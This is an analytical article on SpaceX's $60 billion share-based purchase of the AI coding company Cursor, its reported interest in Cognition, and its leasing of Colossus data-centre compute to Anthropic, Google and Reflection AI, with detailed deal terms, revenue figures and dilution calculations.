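# SpaceX's reported approach to Cognition after its $60 billion purchase of Cursor

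## SpaceX, Cursor and Cognition before April 2026

On 19 August 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had approached Cognition about buying it. Cognition makes Devin, an AI system that writes software. According to Webull's *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX Sought to Buy AI Startup Cognition*, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, denied the report the same day, writing that the company was not for sale "and we haven't been talking", and Musk backed his account. The report drew attention largely because SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor, a competitor of Cognition, for $60 billion in shares five days earlier. A second purchase would have put two of the best-known independent makers of AI coding tools under a single owner that already had some of the largest AI data centres in the world.

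### Code editors, coding agents and what they cost to run

Cursor and Cognition began with different products. Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing code. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025) describes it as a modified version of Microsoft's open-source editor VS Code, with added language models that can generate code and fix bugs. Cognition's Devin is a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a whole software task, including planning, editing files and running tests, with little supervision.

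Suppose someone reports that a mathematics library gets certain logarithms wrong. A developer using an AI code editor opens the project, finds the function that seems to be at fault and asks the model about it. The model suggests changes to a few lines, and the developer accepts them, runs the tests, finds that one still fails, and asks again. The developer stays at the keyboard throughout, though the model may do most of the typing and some of the diagnosis.

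With an agent, the developer hands over the bug report and comes back later to review the result. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, demonstrated this with the logarithm bug, a real bug from the algebra library SymPy. Devin worked in a sealed-off computing environment with its own command line, editor and browser, where it set up the project, reproduced the bug, wrote a fix and tested it. In early 2024 Devin was not yet a dependable service. It resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a test built from real issues in open-source projects. The previous best was 1.96%.

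The two kinds of product have since become more similar. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes Cursor as an editor with built-in agents, and Cognition has owned a code editor since 2025.

Both depend on compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, most of them GPUs. Training uses compute in large blocks, with thousands of GPUs working together on a single model. Daily use takes small amounts continuously, because the model has to run every time a developer asks for something. Agents use more compute than editors because one request can set off dozens of runs, as the agent reads files, tries a change, fails a test and tries another. SpaceX also told investors that agents had meaningfully raised the compute each human request consumes.

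Unlike most software companies, coding companies spend a lot to serve their keenest users. Windsurf, the editor that Cognition now owns, cost more to run than it brought in, mainly because of the cost of other companies' models, according to Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies. Cursor's gross margin was also negative, at about minus 20%, or roughly $1.20 of direct costs for each dollar of sales, according to Asplund's analysis for Sacra, *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*.

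These companies usually describe their size in run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $100 million in March has a run rate of $1.2 billion. If a company doubles in size every few months, its run rate can be several times its actual revenue over the previous twelve months. Run-rate revenue also doesn't account for costs.

### SpaceX's AI division

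Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build the Grok family of models. SpaceX acquired it effective 2 February 2026 and paid $250 billion in stock, according to The Information. Amanda Gerut wrote in a Fortune technology newsletter that the merged company had a reported value of $1.25 trillion. Musk ran both companies, and SpaceX's accounts treat the merger as a transaction between businesses under common control, so the price was not negotiated between independent parties. SpaceX also gained the social network X, which xAI had absorbed in March 2025. xAI became SpaceX's AI division, which was later renamed SpaceXAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence.

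Musk justified the merger mainly by the prospect of data centres in orbit, and the announcement did not mention Grok at all, as Gerut pointed out. That emphasis fits what the division was good at. It brought the first cluster of its Colossus data centre online in 122 days, inside the shell of an existing factory, and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91. By the end of March 2026 the GPUs at the two sites could draw about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. (This is installed capacity. SpaceX cautions that it does not represent actual consumption or use.)

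Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* ranked xAI second to Google among AI developers in the compute it owned, but ranked Grok fifth in adoption, behind the models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The simplest explanation of why SpaceX would want a coding company is probably that it had built computing capacity before it had the customers to use it.

In 2025 SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 it invested $7.7 billion, more than nine times its revenue for the quarter. By Asplund's breakdown, only about $500 million of the 2025 revenue came from Grok, and nearly all the rest came from X. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that much of xAI's revenue came from Musk's other businesses, which suggests that it sold little to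 outside companies.

Coding was a particular weakness. Fortune's newsletter on the merger described a "cutthroat" fight among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to become the platform on which developers build software. X gave Grok a large audience, with 117 million people a month using its AI features by March 2026, but professional developers do not write code inside a social network. In March Musk said that the AI business had not been "built right first time around" and had to be rebuilt from the foundations. By then, a shake-up had led to mass departures. The Information concluded in April that Musk's company could not catch up with the leaders in coding by itself. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), a note for investors, called that month's Cursor agreement an admission that the division was behind.

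SpaceX describes Grok much more favorably in its prospectus, calling it one of the most advanced models in the world. Its main evidence is a benchmark of expert-written science questions, which has little bearing on whether a developer would choose Grok to fix a bug. The prospectus also concedes that the AI business is at an early stage and that its strategy is "still developing".

### Cursor

Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, was founded in 2022 and released the editor in 2023. *Cursor Achieved 1M to 1B in Revenue in Just Two Years* (Walker, 2025) described the speed of its growth as unprecedented for a software company. In November 2025, Anysphere raised $2.3 billion at a $29.3 billion valuation from investors including Google, which competes in the same market. Nolan (2025) reported in December that Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, had no plans to take the company public soon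 and wanted to concentrate on building features.

Published figures for Cursor's revenue conflict from about this point. The company announced in November 2025 that its run-rate revenue had passed $1 billion. In one sentence, Asplund gives both $1.2 billion for the end of 2025 and $4 billion "in 2025". The second date must be a slip for 2026, because Asplund uses the $4 billion to calculate that SpaceX, which agreed to the purchase in June 2026, paid 15 times Cursor's revenue. Cursor therefore entered 2026 at about $1.2 billion, had reached about $4 billion by the middle of the year, and was somewhere in between when it signed its first contract with SpaceX in April.

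| Date | Company or product | Run-rate revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cursor | $65 million | Asplund |
| April 2025 | Cursor | $200 million | Asplund |
| November 2025 | Cursor | just over $1 billion | SiliconANGLE |
| End of 2025 | Cursor | $1.2 billion | Asplund |
| January 2026 | Codex (OpenAI) | $1 billion | Asplund |
| February 2026 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | $2.5 billion | Asplund |
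| April 2026 | Cognition | $492 million | Asplund |
| Mid-2026 | Cursor | $4 billion | Asplund, date corrected |

Despite this growth, Cursor relied on other companies' models, chiefly Anthropic's and OpenAI's, for much of the work its product did. Cursor charged individual developers between $20 and $200 a month, according to Sacra. In February 2025 Anthropic began selling a competing coding agent, Claude Code. It runs in the terminal, the plain text window where developers type commands, so developers who use it don't need Cursor's editor. Claude Code overtook Cursor in run-rate revenue in late 2025, helped by the release of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, that November. OpenAI was also selling a rival agent, Codex, and in February 2026 it added a desktop app that let one person direct several agents at once.

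Cursor was now buying AI models, its main input, from its competitors. They set the price, could sell the same models directly to Cursor's customers, and could restrict supply. In June 2025, Windsurf disclosed that Anthropic had significantly reduced Windsurf's direct access to its models, The American Bazaar recounted. OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy Windsurf at the time. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did the same to Cursor, but Cursor's managers almost certainly knew what had happened to Windsurf.

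They responded by declaring a state of emergency and giving priority to training their own model. Cursor had already launched one, Composer, in 2025, and followed it with Composer 2, which performed better at a lower cost. The company had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January 2026, according to SpaceX's prospectus. But training a model good enough to replace Anthropic's takes a very large cluster of GPUs, and SpaceX was one of the few companies with one to spare. In April, it agreed to supply Cursor with compute under a contract that included an option to buy the whole company.

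### Cognition

Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan, all former competitive programmers, founded Cognition. The company dates its start to 2024, though some press accounts give 2023. It introduced Devin on 12 March 2024, with a waiting list for access, and had raised $21 million in a funding round led by the venture capital firm Founders Fund. From the beginning, Cognition sold the idea that engineers would delegate tasks and check the results. Cursor, which began as a code editor, adopted that idea later.

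Cognition acquired its code editor by buying Windsurf in 2025. OpenAI had reportedly offered $3 billion for Windsurf that April, but the deal fell through. In July, Google paid $2.3 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired its founders, Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen, along with several researchers. Most of the 250 employees stayed at Windsurf, which still had a product and paying customers. Within days, Cognition agreed to buy what remained of the company for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025).

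Cognition acquired Windsurf's intellectual property, brand, and engineering and sales teams, according to Verdict, along with $82 million in annual recurring revenue, more than 350 business customers and hundreds of thousands of daily users. This gave Cognition an established route to customers, which Google had not acquired when it paid for the people and a licence to the technology. SpaceX's later interest in coding companies looks less unusual given that OpenAI and Google had each been willing to commit billions of dollars to Windsurf a year before, when Windsurf was a fraction of Cursor's eventual size.

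In September 2025, two months after the Windsurf purchase, investors valued Cognition at $10.2 billion, about a third of Cursor's valuation that November. Cognition had some of the same exposure to outside suppliers as Cursor, but presented it as a selling point. In *Do it all with Devin* (2026), Cognition promises customers that it will combine whichever models suit the work, including its own, and will not tie them to one provider.

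## How a computing contract became a $60 billion purchase, April to August 2026

SpaceX announced its agreement with Cursor in a post on X on 21 April 2026. The agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). The prospectus for SpaceX's stock-market listing describes two contracts, one for computing power and one for the purchase option, with part of the $10 billion assigned to each.

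### What SpaceX and Cursor gave each other

Under the compute agreement, SpaceX gave Cursor the use of GPU clusters. In its prospectus summary, SpaceX calls this "certain GPU cluster compute capacity" and gives no amount. Quartz (2026) reported that SpaceX, in its April announcement, put the power of its Colossus data centre at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips. That figure covers the whole data centre, which SpaceX also needed for Grok, so it doesn't show how much capacity Cursor received.

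Cursor supplied staff, datasets, technical documentation, workflows, prompts and software code, according to Nordqvist's *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (2026). Most of these would be very valuable to a competitor. The people who had built Composer, for instance, would have known which data had helped and which had wasted GPU time.

When the contract ended, SpaceX could take back its GPUs, and Cursor would keep any models it had trained on them. But Cursor could not take back what SpaceX's engineers had learned, even if the contract required SpaceX to delete files. That probably helps explain why SpaceX would owe Cursor such a large payment if it decided not to buy.

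SpaceX told investors that the two companies would improve existing models, including Grok, and might develop new ones jointly. It also expected that records of how developers use Cursor would help train Grok, and it hoped to reach more programmers with its models. Within four months, on 12 August, SpaceX released the first joint result, Grok 4.6, which it had trained with Cursor.

### The option and the two fees

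The option agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor at an equity value of $60.0 billion. Equity value is the value of all a company's shares, so it includes the company's cash. The contract fixed the price in dollars, but once SpaceX had listed, it would pay in its own Class A shares, the kind it was about to sell to the public. The number of shares would depend on their market price just before the purchase closed.

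SpaceX's right to buy Cursor was exclusive and ran for 30 days after SpaceX's listing, according to ABI Research's *SpaceX Signs US$60 Billion Merger Agreement with Cursor* (2026). An exclusive right would have stopped Cursor from selling itself to another buyer in the meantime. SpaceX listed in June, so it had to decide much earlier than "later this year" might suggest.

If SpaceX chose to terminate the option agreement, it owed Cursor two sums:

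- a $1.5 billion termination fee under the option agreement
- an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" under the compute agreement

Both fees were also due if Cursor terminated because SpaceX had materially breached the option agreement, though Cursor first had to give notice and allow time to fix the breach. SpaceX would pay the fees in cash, or in Class A shares if it had not completed its listing when they came due.

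The $8.5 billion fee reveals more about the deal than the $1.5 billion fee that Fortune (2026) highlighted in its account of the prospectus. The larger fee's name suggests payment for work Cursor had already done, deferred until SpaceX decided whether to buy the company. On that reading, Cursor was working on credit from April onwards, and SpaceX would pay either by buying the company or by handing over the $8.5 billion. The April announcement fits this reading, because SpaceX described the $10 billion there as payment for the companies' work together.

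The rule on cash and shares protected SpaceX while it was private. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists $24.7 billion in cash at the end of 2025. A $10 billion payment would have taken 40% of that while the AI division was investing more than $7 billion a quarter. After the listing, SpaceX expected to have at least $74 billion of new money and could afford to pay in cash.

### When buying was the better choice

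Once SpaceX had signed, it could avoid paying the $10 billion only by buying Cursor. This meant that buying was the better choice if Cursor was worth more than $50 billion to SpaceX, even though the price was $60 billion. At a value of exactly $50 billion, SpaceX would lose $10 billion whether it bought Cursor or walked away.

| Value of Cursor to SpaceX | Result of buying | Result of walking away | Better choice |
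|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | −$20 billion | −$10 billion | Walk away |
| $50 billion | −$10 billion | −$10 billion | No difference |
| $55 billion | −$5 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |
| $60 billion | 0 | −$10 billion | Buy |
| $70 billion | +$10 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |

If SpaceX valued Cursor at $55 billion, it would be overpaying by $5 billion but would still be right to go ahead. On this arithmetic, the $60 billion purchase shows only that SpaceX valued Cursor at more than $50 billion, not necessarily at $60 billion.

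Outside investors had been ready to accept almost exactly that figure. SpaceX's deal displaced a funding round in which Cursor was to raise $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation, according to Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026). SpaceX therefore had reason to buy if it valued Cursor even slightly more highly than those investors did. It probably did, because it would get control, a team of engineers and a product in which to sell its own models, while the investors would have held a small stake with little say in the business.

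The price also stayed fixed while Cursor grew. By Asplund's revenue figures, $60 billion was 50 times Cursor's run-rate revenue at the end of 2025 and 15 times in the middle of 2026. From the day it signed the option, SpaceX was likely to buy Cursor unless Cursor's business or the market for AI companies collapsed.

The $50 billion threshold is a simplification, though, and some of what it leaves out is large.

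SpaceX would pay the fees in cash after its listing, but would pay for Cursor in shares. If its managers thought the shares were worth only 80% of their market price, paying $60 billion in shares would cost $48 billion by their valuation, and the threshold would drop to $38 billion. If they thought the market was undervaluing SpaceX by a similar margin, the threshold would rise above $60 billion. Musk and his colleagues knew much more about SpaceX than the market did, so their own view of the share price could easily have mattered more than the fee.

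The table also treats the $10 billion as a total loss, but SpaceX would presumably have kept any improvements to Grok from the joint work even if it hadn't bought Cursor. If those improvements were worth $5 billion, walking away would have cost a net $5 billion, and the threshold would have been $55 billion. On the other hand, if SpaceX had turned Cursor down, Cursor would have had $10 billion to spend and could have sold itself to OpenAI or Google. SpaceX may have been willing to pay a good deal to prevent that.

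SpaceX would have owed the fees if it chose to terminate the deal or if its own breach led Cursor to do so. These conditions do not cover a ban by a competition authority, so they leave open who would have paid what in that case.

### Why Cursor accepted

Cursor attributed the partnership to a shortage of computing capacity, which it said in April had limited how far it could scale its models. It said it planned to use Colossus for larger training runs. Truell called the partnership "a meaningful step" towards building the best place to write code with AI. Futurum Group cites another reason, the pressure on Cursor's margins from the companies that supplied its models.

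Cursor could have rented enough GPUs with the $2 billion from the funding round, but only for a while. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX the following month, that would have covered a cluster of about 325,000 GPUs for roughly seven weeks. Cursor might not have needed that many, and it already had $2.7 billion in cash, but it also had to fund a loss-making product.

The financial terms were good for Cursor whatever SpaceX decided. In the funding round, Cursor would have given up about 4% of the company for $2 billion. If SpaceX decided not to buy it, Cursor would receive $10 billion without giving up any shares. That is five times the money from the round and nearly four times the cash Cursor held at the end of January. Futurum Group calls the $10 billion a floor, which seems right, provided the contract's conditions for the fees were met. If SpaceX did buy Cursor, the owners would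 get $60 billion, a fifth more than the valuation in the round and about double the $29.3 billion valuation of the previous November.

There was little public competition to buy Cursor. Microsoft, whose VS Code editor is the basis of Cursor's product, reportedly considered buying the company but decided not to bid, according to Futurum Group. Microsoft's interest therefore doesn't provide a second price to compare with SpaceX's, but it suggests that Cursor's board had few other buyers who could both pay $60 billion and supply a very large GPU cluster.

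Cursor mostly gave up control over what happened next. SpaceX alone would decide whether to buy. In the intervening months, Cursor would share its methods with a company that made competing models, and it could collect the fees on its own initiative only if SpaceX broke the agreement. Cursor also gave up any increase in value above $60 billion. If its growth had made it worth $80 billion by July, SpaceX could still have bought it at the April price. That was a real concession, since Cursor's run-rate revenue roughly tripled in the first half of the year. I would guess that the owners accepted the terms as insurance, because Claude Code was also growing fast and Cursor was still paying Anthropic for models.

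### The listing and the merger agreement

SpaceX took an option in April instead of buying Cursor outright partly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Futurum Group argues that it needed AI revenue and credibility before the sale. The option let SpaceX present Cursor to investors as part of its strategy without yet paying for it. Fortune noted in May that the purchase was not guaranteed but was clearly a key part of SpaceX's pitch to the markets. Waiting also let SpaceX pay in shares with a public market price, so Cursor's owners could see what the shares were worth.

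In its prospectus of 3 June, SpaceX offered 555.6 million Class A shares at an expected $135 each, with up to 83.3 million more for the underwriters, the banks managing the sale. Trading began on Friday 12 June. SpaceX raised a record $86 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B*, which matches the sale of all of these shares at $135. By the close on Monday, the company's market value was more than $2.5 trillion. With about 13.16 billion shares outstanding, that is roughly $190 a share, 40% above the offering price.

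SpaceX and Cursor announced their merger agreement the next morning, Tuesday 16 June. SpaceX had used four of its 30 days. The agreement turned SpaceX's right to buy into a commitment, subject to antitrust clearance, and the companies expected to close in the third quarter. ABI Research reports that the agreement included a $10 billion break-up fee for SpaceX, the same total as in April.

SpaceX may have moved quickly because it had mostly decided in April to buy Cursor. Musk also did not have to win over the new shareholders, because he expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the listing.

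The contract SpaceX signed on 16 June set the number of shares by the market price just before closing, which was two months away, so signing while the share price was soaring did not lock in the higher price. At $190 a share, $60 billion comes to 316 million shares, compared with 444 million at the listing price.

### Regulatory clearance

US law requires companies planning a merger this large to notify the antitrust authorities and then wait, normally 30 days. An in-depth investigation usually adds many months. SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) reports that SpaceX had completed the regulatory steps by 12 August. The merger took effect on 14 August, 59 days after the announcement, which is almost certainly too soon for an in-depth US investigation.

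The quick clearance isn't very surprising. Competition authorities worry most about mergers between close competitors, and SpaceX had little coding business that competed with Cursor. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) says that SpaceX's AI division had previously seen limited adoption by businesses. Buying Cognition would have been harder to clear on these grounds, since SpaceX would already have owned Cursor, one of Cognition's direct competitors.

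### How the share price set the number of shares

The contract valued SpaceX's shares at their volume-weighted average closing price over the seven trading days before the merger closed. For a closing on Friday 14 August, those days ran from 5 to 13 August. Volume weighting gives days with more trading more influence. If 10 million shares trade on a day when the price closes at $140, and 30 million on a day when it closes at $150, the weighted average is $147.50, compared with a simple average of $145. Using seven days instead of one also reduces the effect of a single unusual day.

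A Cursor shareholder entitled to 1% of the $60 billion was due $600 million of SpaceX stock. That would be 4 million shares at an average price of $150, or 5 million at $120. Until closing, SpaceX's existing shareholders carried the risk of a falling share price, because SpaceX had to issue more new shares if the price fell. After closing, Cursor's former owners shared that risk.

SpaceX's closing filing, as Nordqvist reports it, gives these numbers:

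| Former Cursor holding | SpaceX shares or awards |
|---|---|
| Common and preferred shares | 389,289,254 shares |
| Vested restricted stock units, before tax withholding | 1,752,426 shares |
| Unvested restricted stock units | about 29.1 million, replaced with SpaceX awards |
| Options | about 44.4 million, replaced with SpaceX awards |

A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share, usually after a period of service. It vests when the employee has met the conditions. An option lets the employee buy a share at a fixed price.

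The first two rows add up to 391.04 million shares. The average price per share must have been below $153.44, which is $60 billion divided by that total, because the $60 billion was a fully diluted value. It also covered the awards in the last two rows, for which SpaceX issued no shares at closing.

Including the awards gives a closer estimate, assuming the filing counts them in SpaceX shares. Adding the unvested stock units brings the total to 420.1 million shares and lowers the price to about $143. Adding the options too, counting each as a full share, brings the total to 464.5 million and the price to about $129. An option is worth less than a full share because the employee has to pay to use it, so the average price was probably between $129 and $143. SpaceX had sold its shares in June for $135, which is within that range.

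| Share price | Shares and awards needed for $60 billion | Percentage of the shares outstanding in July |
|---|---|---|
| $135, at the listing | 444 million | 3.4% |
| About $190, at the close on 15 June | 316 million | 2.4% |
| $129 to $143, estimated average before closing | 420 to 465 million | 3.2% to 3.5% |

SpaceX's shares had lost at least a fifth of their value since the day before the merger agreement, and probably more than a quarter. The fall did not change the dollar value of what Cursor's owners received, but SpaceX had to give them at least 75 million more shares than it would have at the 15 June price, at the expense of its existing shareholders.

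### What the purchase cost SpaceX's shareholders

SpaceX had 13.18 billion shares of both classes outstanding on 28 July. The 391 million shares for Cursor's stock and vested units came to about 3% of that, so someone who owned 1% of SpaceX before the merger owned about 0.97% afterwards. SpaceX's third-quarter report lists 13.58 billion shares on 15 October, about 400 million more, and the Cursor purchase can explain nearly all of the increase. The replacement awards will dilute shareholders further as employees stay long enough to earn them or exercise their options.

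The effect on control was much smaller. Cursor's owners received Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares, most of which Musk holds, carry ten. Based on the October share count, the new shares carried about 0.6% of the votes.

At the end of January, Cursor had $3.1 billion in assets, mostly cash, and about $550 million in liabilities. Its net assets were therefore about $2.55 billion, or about 4% of the $60 billion purchase price. SpaceX expected to record most of the rest of the price as goodwill, the accounting term for what a buyer pays beyond the fair value of the assets it can identify.

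Whether the price was reasonable depends partly on which revenue figure one uses. Nordqvist divides the $60 billion by the $2.6 billion of annualised revenue from business customers that Reuters reported in June, and gets a multiple of 23. Asplund divides it by total run-rate revenue of $4 billion and gets 15. Both multiples can be right if individual subscribers account for the $1.4 billion difference in revenue.

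Analysts at the investment research firm Morningstar thought the deal made little difference to SpaceX's shareholders. In *SpaceX*, a note on the share issue, they called the purchase "more or less value-neutral", with the dilution offsetting the revenue they expected from business customers, and lowered their estimate of SpaceX's fair value from $63 a share to $62. They also thought the shares were heavily overpriced. At $62 each, the 391 million shares that SpaceX issued for Cursor would be worth about $24 billion, well under half the advertised price of $60 billion. To get more than $24 billion, Cursor's former owners would have to sell while the market price was still above Morningstar's estimate.

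## The computing power SpaceX rented out for cash, from May 2026

On 6 May 2026, two weeks after SpaceX announced its agreement with Cursor, Anthropic said it would rent all the computing capacity at one of SpaceX's data centres. Google and Reflection AI, a young company that develops open-source models, signed rental contracts in June. All three compete with SpaceX's AI division. They agreed to pay cash, whereas Cursor had supplied staff, data and an option to buy the company.

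### The Colossus data centres

Colossus 1 in Memphis, the older and smaller of SpaceX's two main sites, has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and about 300 megawatts of power capacity. SpaceX's total capacity was 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025, about one gigawatt at the end of March 2026 and 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June, according to SiliconANGLE. Colossus 1 therefore made up about a fifth of the June total. Musk planned to have more than a million GPUs running by the end of the year, mostly recent Blackwell chips at the second site, Colossus II, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters reporting.

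SpaceX spent about $15.8 billion on AI compute in the second quarter, or 86% of its capital spending, according to figures in Bavto (2026). That is more than the AI division invested in all of 2025. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that SpaceX's total capital spending rose again in the third quarter, to $19.6 billion. If AI's share stayed the same, about $17 billion of that went to AI.

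### Anthropic's contract and its amendments

SpaceX disclosed the price of the Anthropic deal in its prospectus on 20 May, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. By 20 May, the deal also covered part of Colossus II. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title, but SpaceX would earn that much only if neither company ended the deal early.

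*Anthropic and SpaceX*, a commentary by Cape Fear Advisors (2026) that compares the two companies' filings, reports that SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs and stated that neither side could give notice in the first three months. With the 90-day notice period, the minimum term is about six months, which matches Musk's description of the deal on X as a 180-day lease. Six months at the full rate is $7.5 billion, one-sixth of the advertised total.

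The companies have since enlarged the deal at least once. In late September, Reuters found a maximum of $84.5 billion in Anthropic's listing documents, and the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October gave a higher figure.

| Terms disclosed | Monthly fee at full capacity | Maximum total | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2026 | $1.25 billion | nearly $45 billion | early November 2026 |
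| Late September 2026 | not reported | $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
| 26 October 2026 | about $3.1 billion, from December | $120.5 billion | early April and end of May 2027, for two separate agreements |

The October figures don't quite fit a contract that still ends in May 2029. At $3.1 billion a month, the 30 months from December 2026 to May 2029 come to $93 billion. Paying the full rate from May to November 2026, which Anthropic did not do, would have added only $21.7 billion. Either the agreements now run later into 2029 or the maximum includes capacity that Anthropic may never take.

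Cape Fear Advisors found that no SpaceX filing since the June prospectus has named Anthropic. In the third-quarter report, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5.03 billion, to a "Customer B". Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B was Anthropic. The amount supports this, since it averages about $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June and December rates.

### Google and Reflection AI

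Google's contract, signed on 5 June, runs from October 2026 through June 2029 at $920 million a month, or about $30 billion in all. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google could terminate if SpaceX failed to provide the Nvidia chips by 30 September. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), a Chinese business site's article based on Reuters reporting, puts the capacity at about 110,000 GPUs and says the fee is lower before October. Gerut still listed Google among SpaceX's customers on 20 October, so Google probably did not terminate. SpaceX told investors in August that its cloud agreements generally allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period, and Google's contract may well include the same term.

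Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029, about $6.3 billion over 42 months, to rent Nvidia GB300 systems at Colossus II. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia reportedly invested about $800 million in Reflection in 2025. The rent is $1.8 billion a year, more than twice that investment, so Reflection will need much more money from investors or customers to stay for the full term.

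### Monthly income and the price of a GPU-hour

At the rates agreed by the end of June, the three contracts would bring in $2.32 billion a month, or about $28 billion a year. Anthropic's larger fee raises the total from December to about $4.17 billion a month, or $50 billion a year. That annual figure is more than 15 times the AI division's revenue in 2025.

| Customer | Monthly fee, June terms | Monthly fee, December 2026 | GPUs disclosed | Price per GPU-hour |
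|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | about 325,000, June terms | $5.27, June terms |
| Google | $920 million, from October | $920 million | about 110,000 | $11.46 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million, from July | $150 million | none | – |
| Total | $2.32 billion | about $4.17 billion | | |

SpaceX still has to pay for electricity, staff and the chips out of these fees. Its capital spending averaged $6.5 billion a month in the third quarter, so even the December fees would cover less than two-thirds of it.

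Much of this income is also uncertain. The contracts total about $81 billion on the June terms, but SiliconANGLE reported that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried only $14.1 billion in contracted sales. That is close to the $13.9 billion that all three customers would pay in six months, so SpaceX probably counted little beyond the months in which its customers could not cancel.

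A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. An average month has 730 hours, so Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs provide about 237 million GPU-hours, and its monthly fee of $1.25 billion works out to $5.27 per GPU-hour. The fee also covers chips at Colossus II, so using only the 220,000 GPUs in the first announcement would overstate the price at $7.78. The same calculation for Google gives $11.46, more than twice Anthropic's price.

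Google is probably paying for better chips. Much of Anthropic's original capacity was at Colossus 1, which has a mix of older and newer GPUs, and a newer GPU can do several times the work of an older one in an hour. Google's fee also covers related computing resources. The price difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Google got a worse deal or that the market price doubled in a month.

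Anthropic's October terms did not include a GPU count. The extra $1.85 billion a month would pay for about 480,000 more GPUs at Anthropic's June price, or about 220,000 at Google's price. Either would be a large share of the million GPUs Musk wanted running by the end of the year.

### Why buyers were short of compute while SpaceX had some to spare

Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Ji wrote in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that the Colossus capacity would let the company raise its caps on how much each customer could use Claude Code. SpaceX was thus helping the main competitor of Cursor, which it held an option to buy. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, up 1,300%, and it earned more than two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on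 the hook for billions in compute*. With those margins, Anthropic could pay a high price for GPUs and still profit, as long as it got them quickly.

In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments. It said in its amended prospectus that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Anthropic did not name the supplier, but the sum is almost exactly what Customer B paid SpaceX. Anthropic also plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity when it becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would replace the SpaceX agreements first, which seems reasonable given their price and short notice period.

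SpaceX also described the market as short of compute. In May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, asked SpaceX why it had not filed the Anthropic contracts with its prospectus. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on the contracts, because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. SpaceX had an obvious interest in giving that answer, but it signed Google as a customer four days later and Reflection within the month.

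SpaceX had capacity to spare partly because Colossus 1 was poorly suited to training Grok. On 12 June Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had delays sending data between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations made the delays worse, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). 虎嗅网 also reports that the mixed chips delayed Grok's training, and that SpaceX moved the work to Colossus II and left much of Colossus 1 idle.

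These faults matter much more for training a model than for inference, which is using the model to answer customers' questions. In a large training run, the GPUs each process part of the data, then combine their results before any can start the next step. If the newer chips take one second and the older ones take two, the newer chips sit idle half the time, unless engineers divide the work unevenly to suit each type. A slow network adds to the wait at every step. In inference, one GPU or a small group can answer a question without waiting for the rest of the data centre, so an older chip gives a slower answer but doesn't delay the others. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company would use Colossus for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

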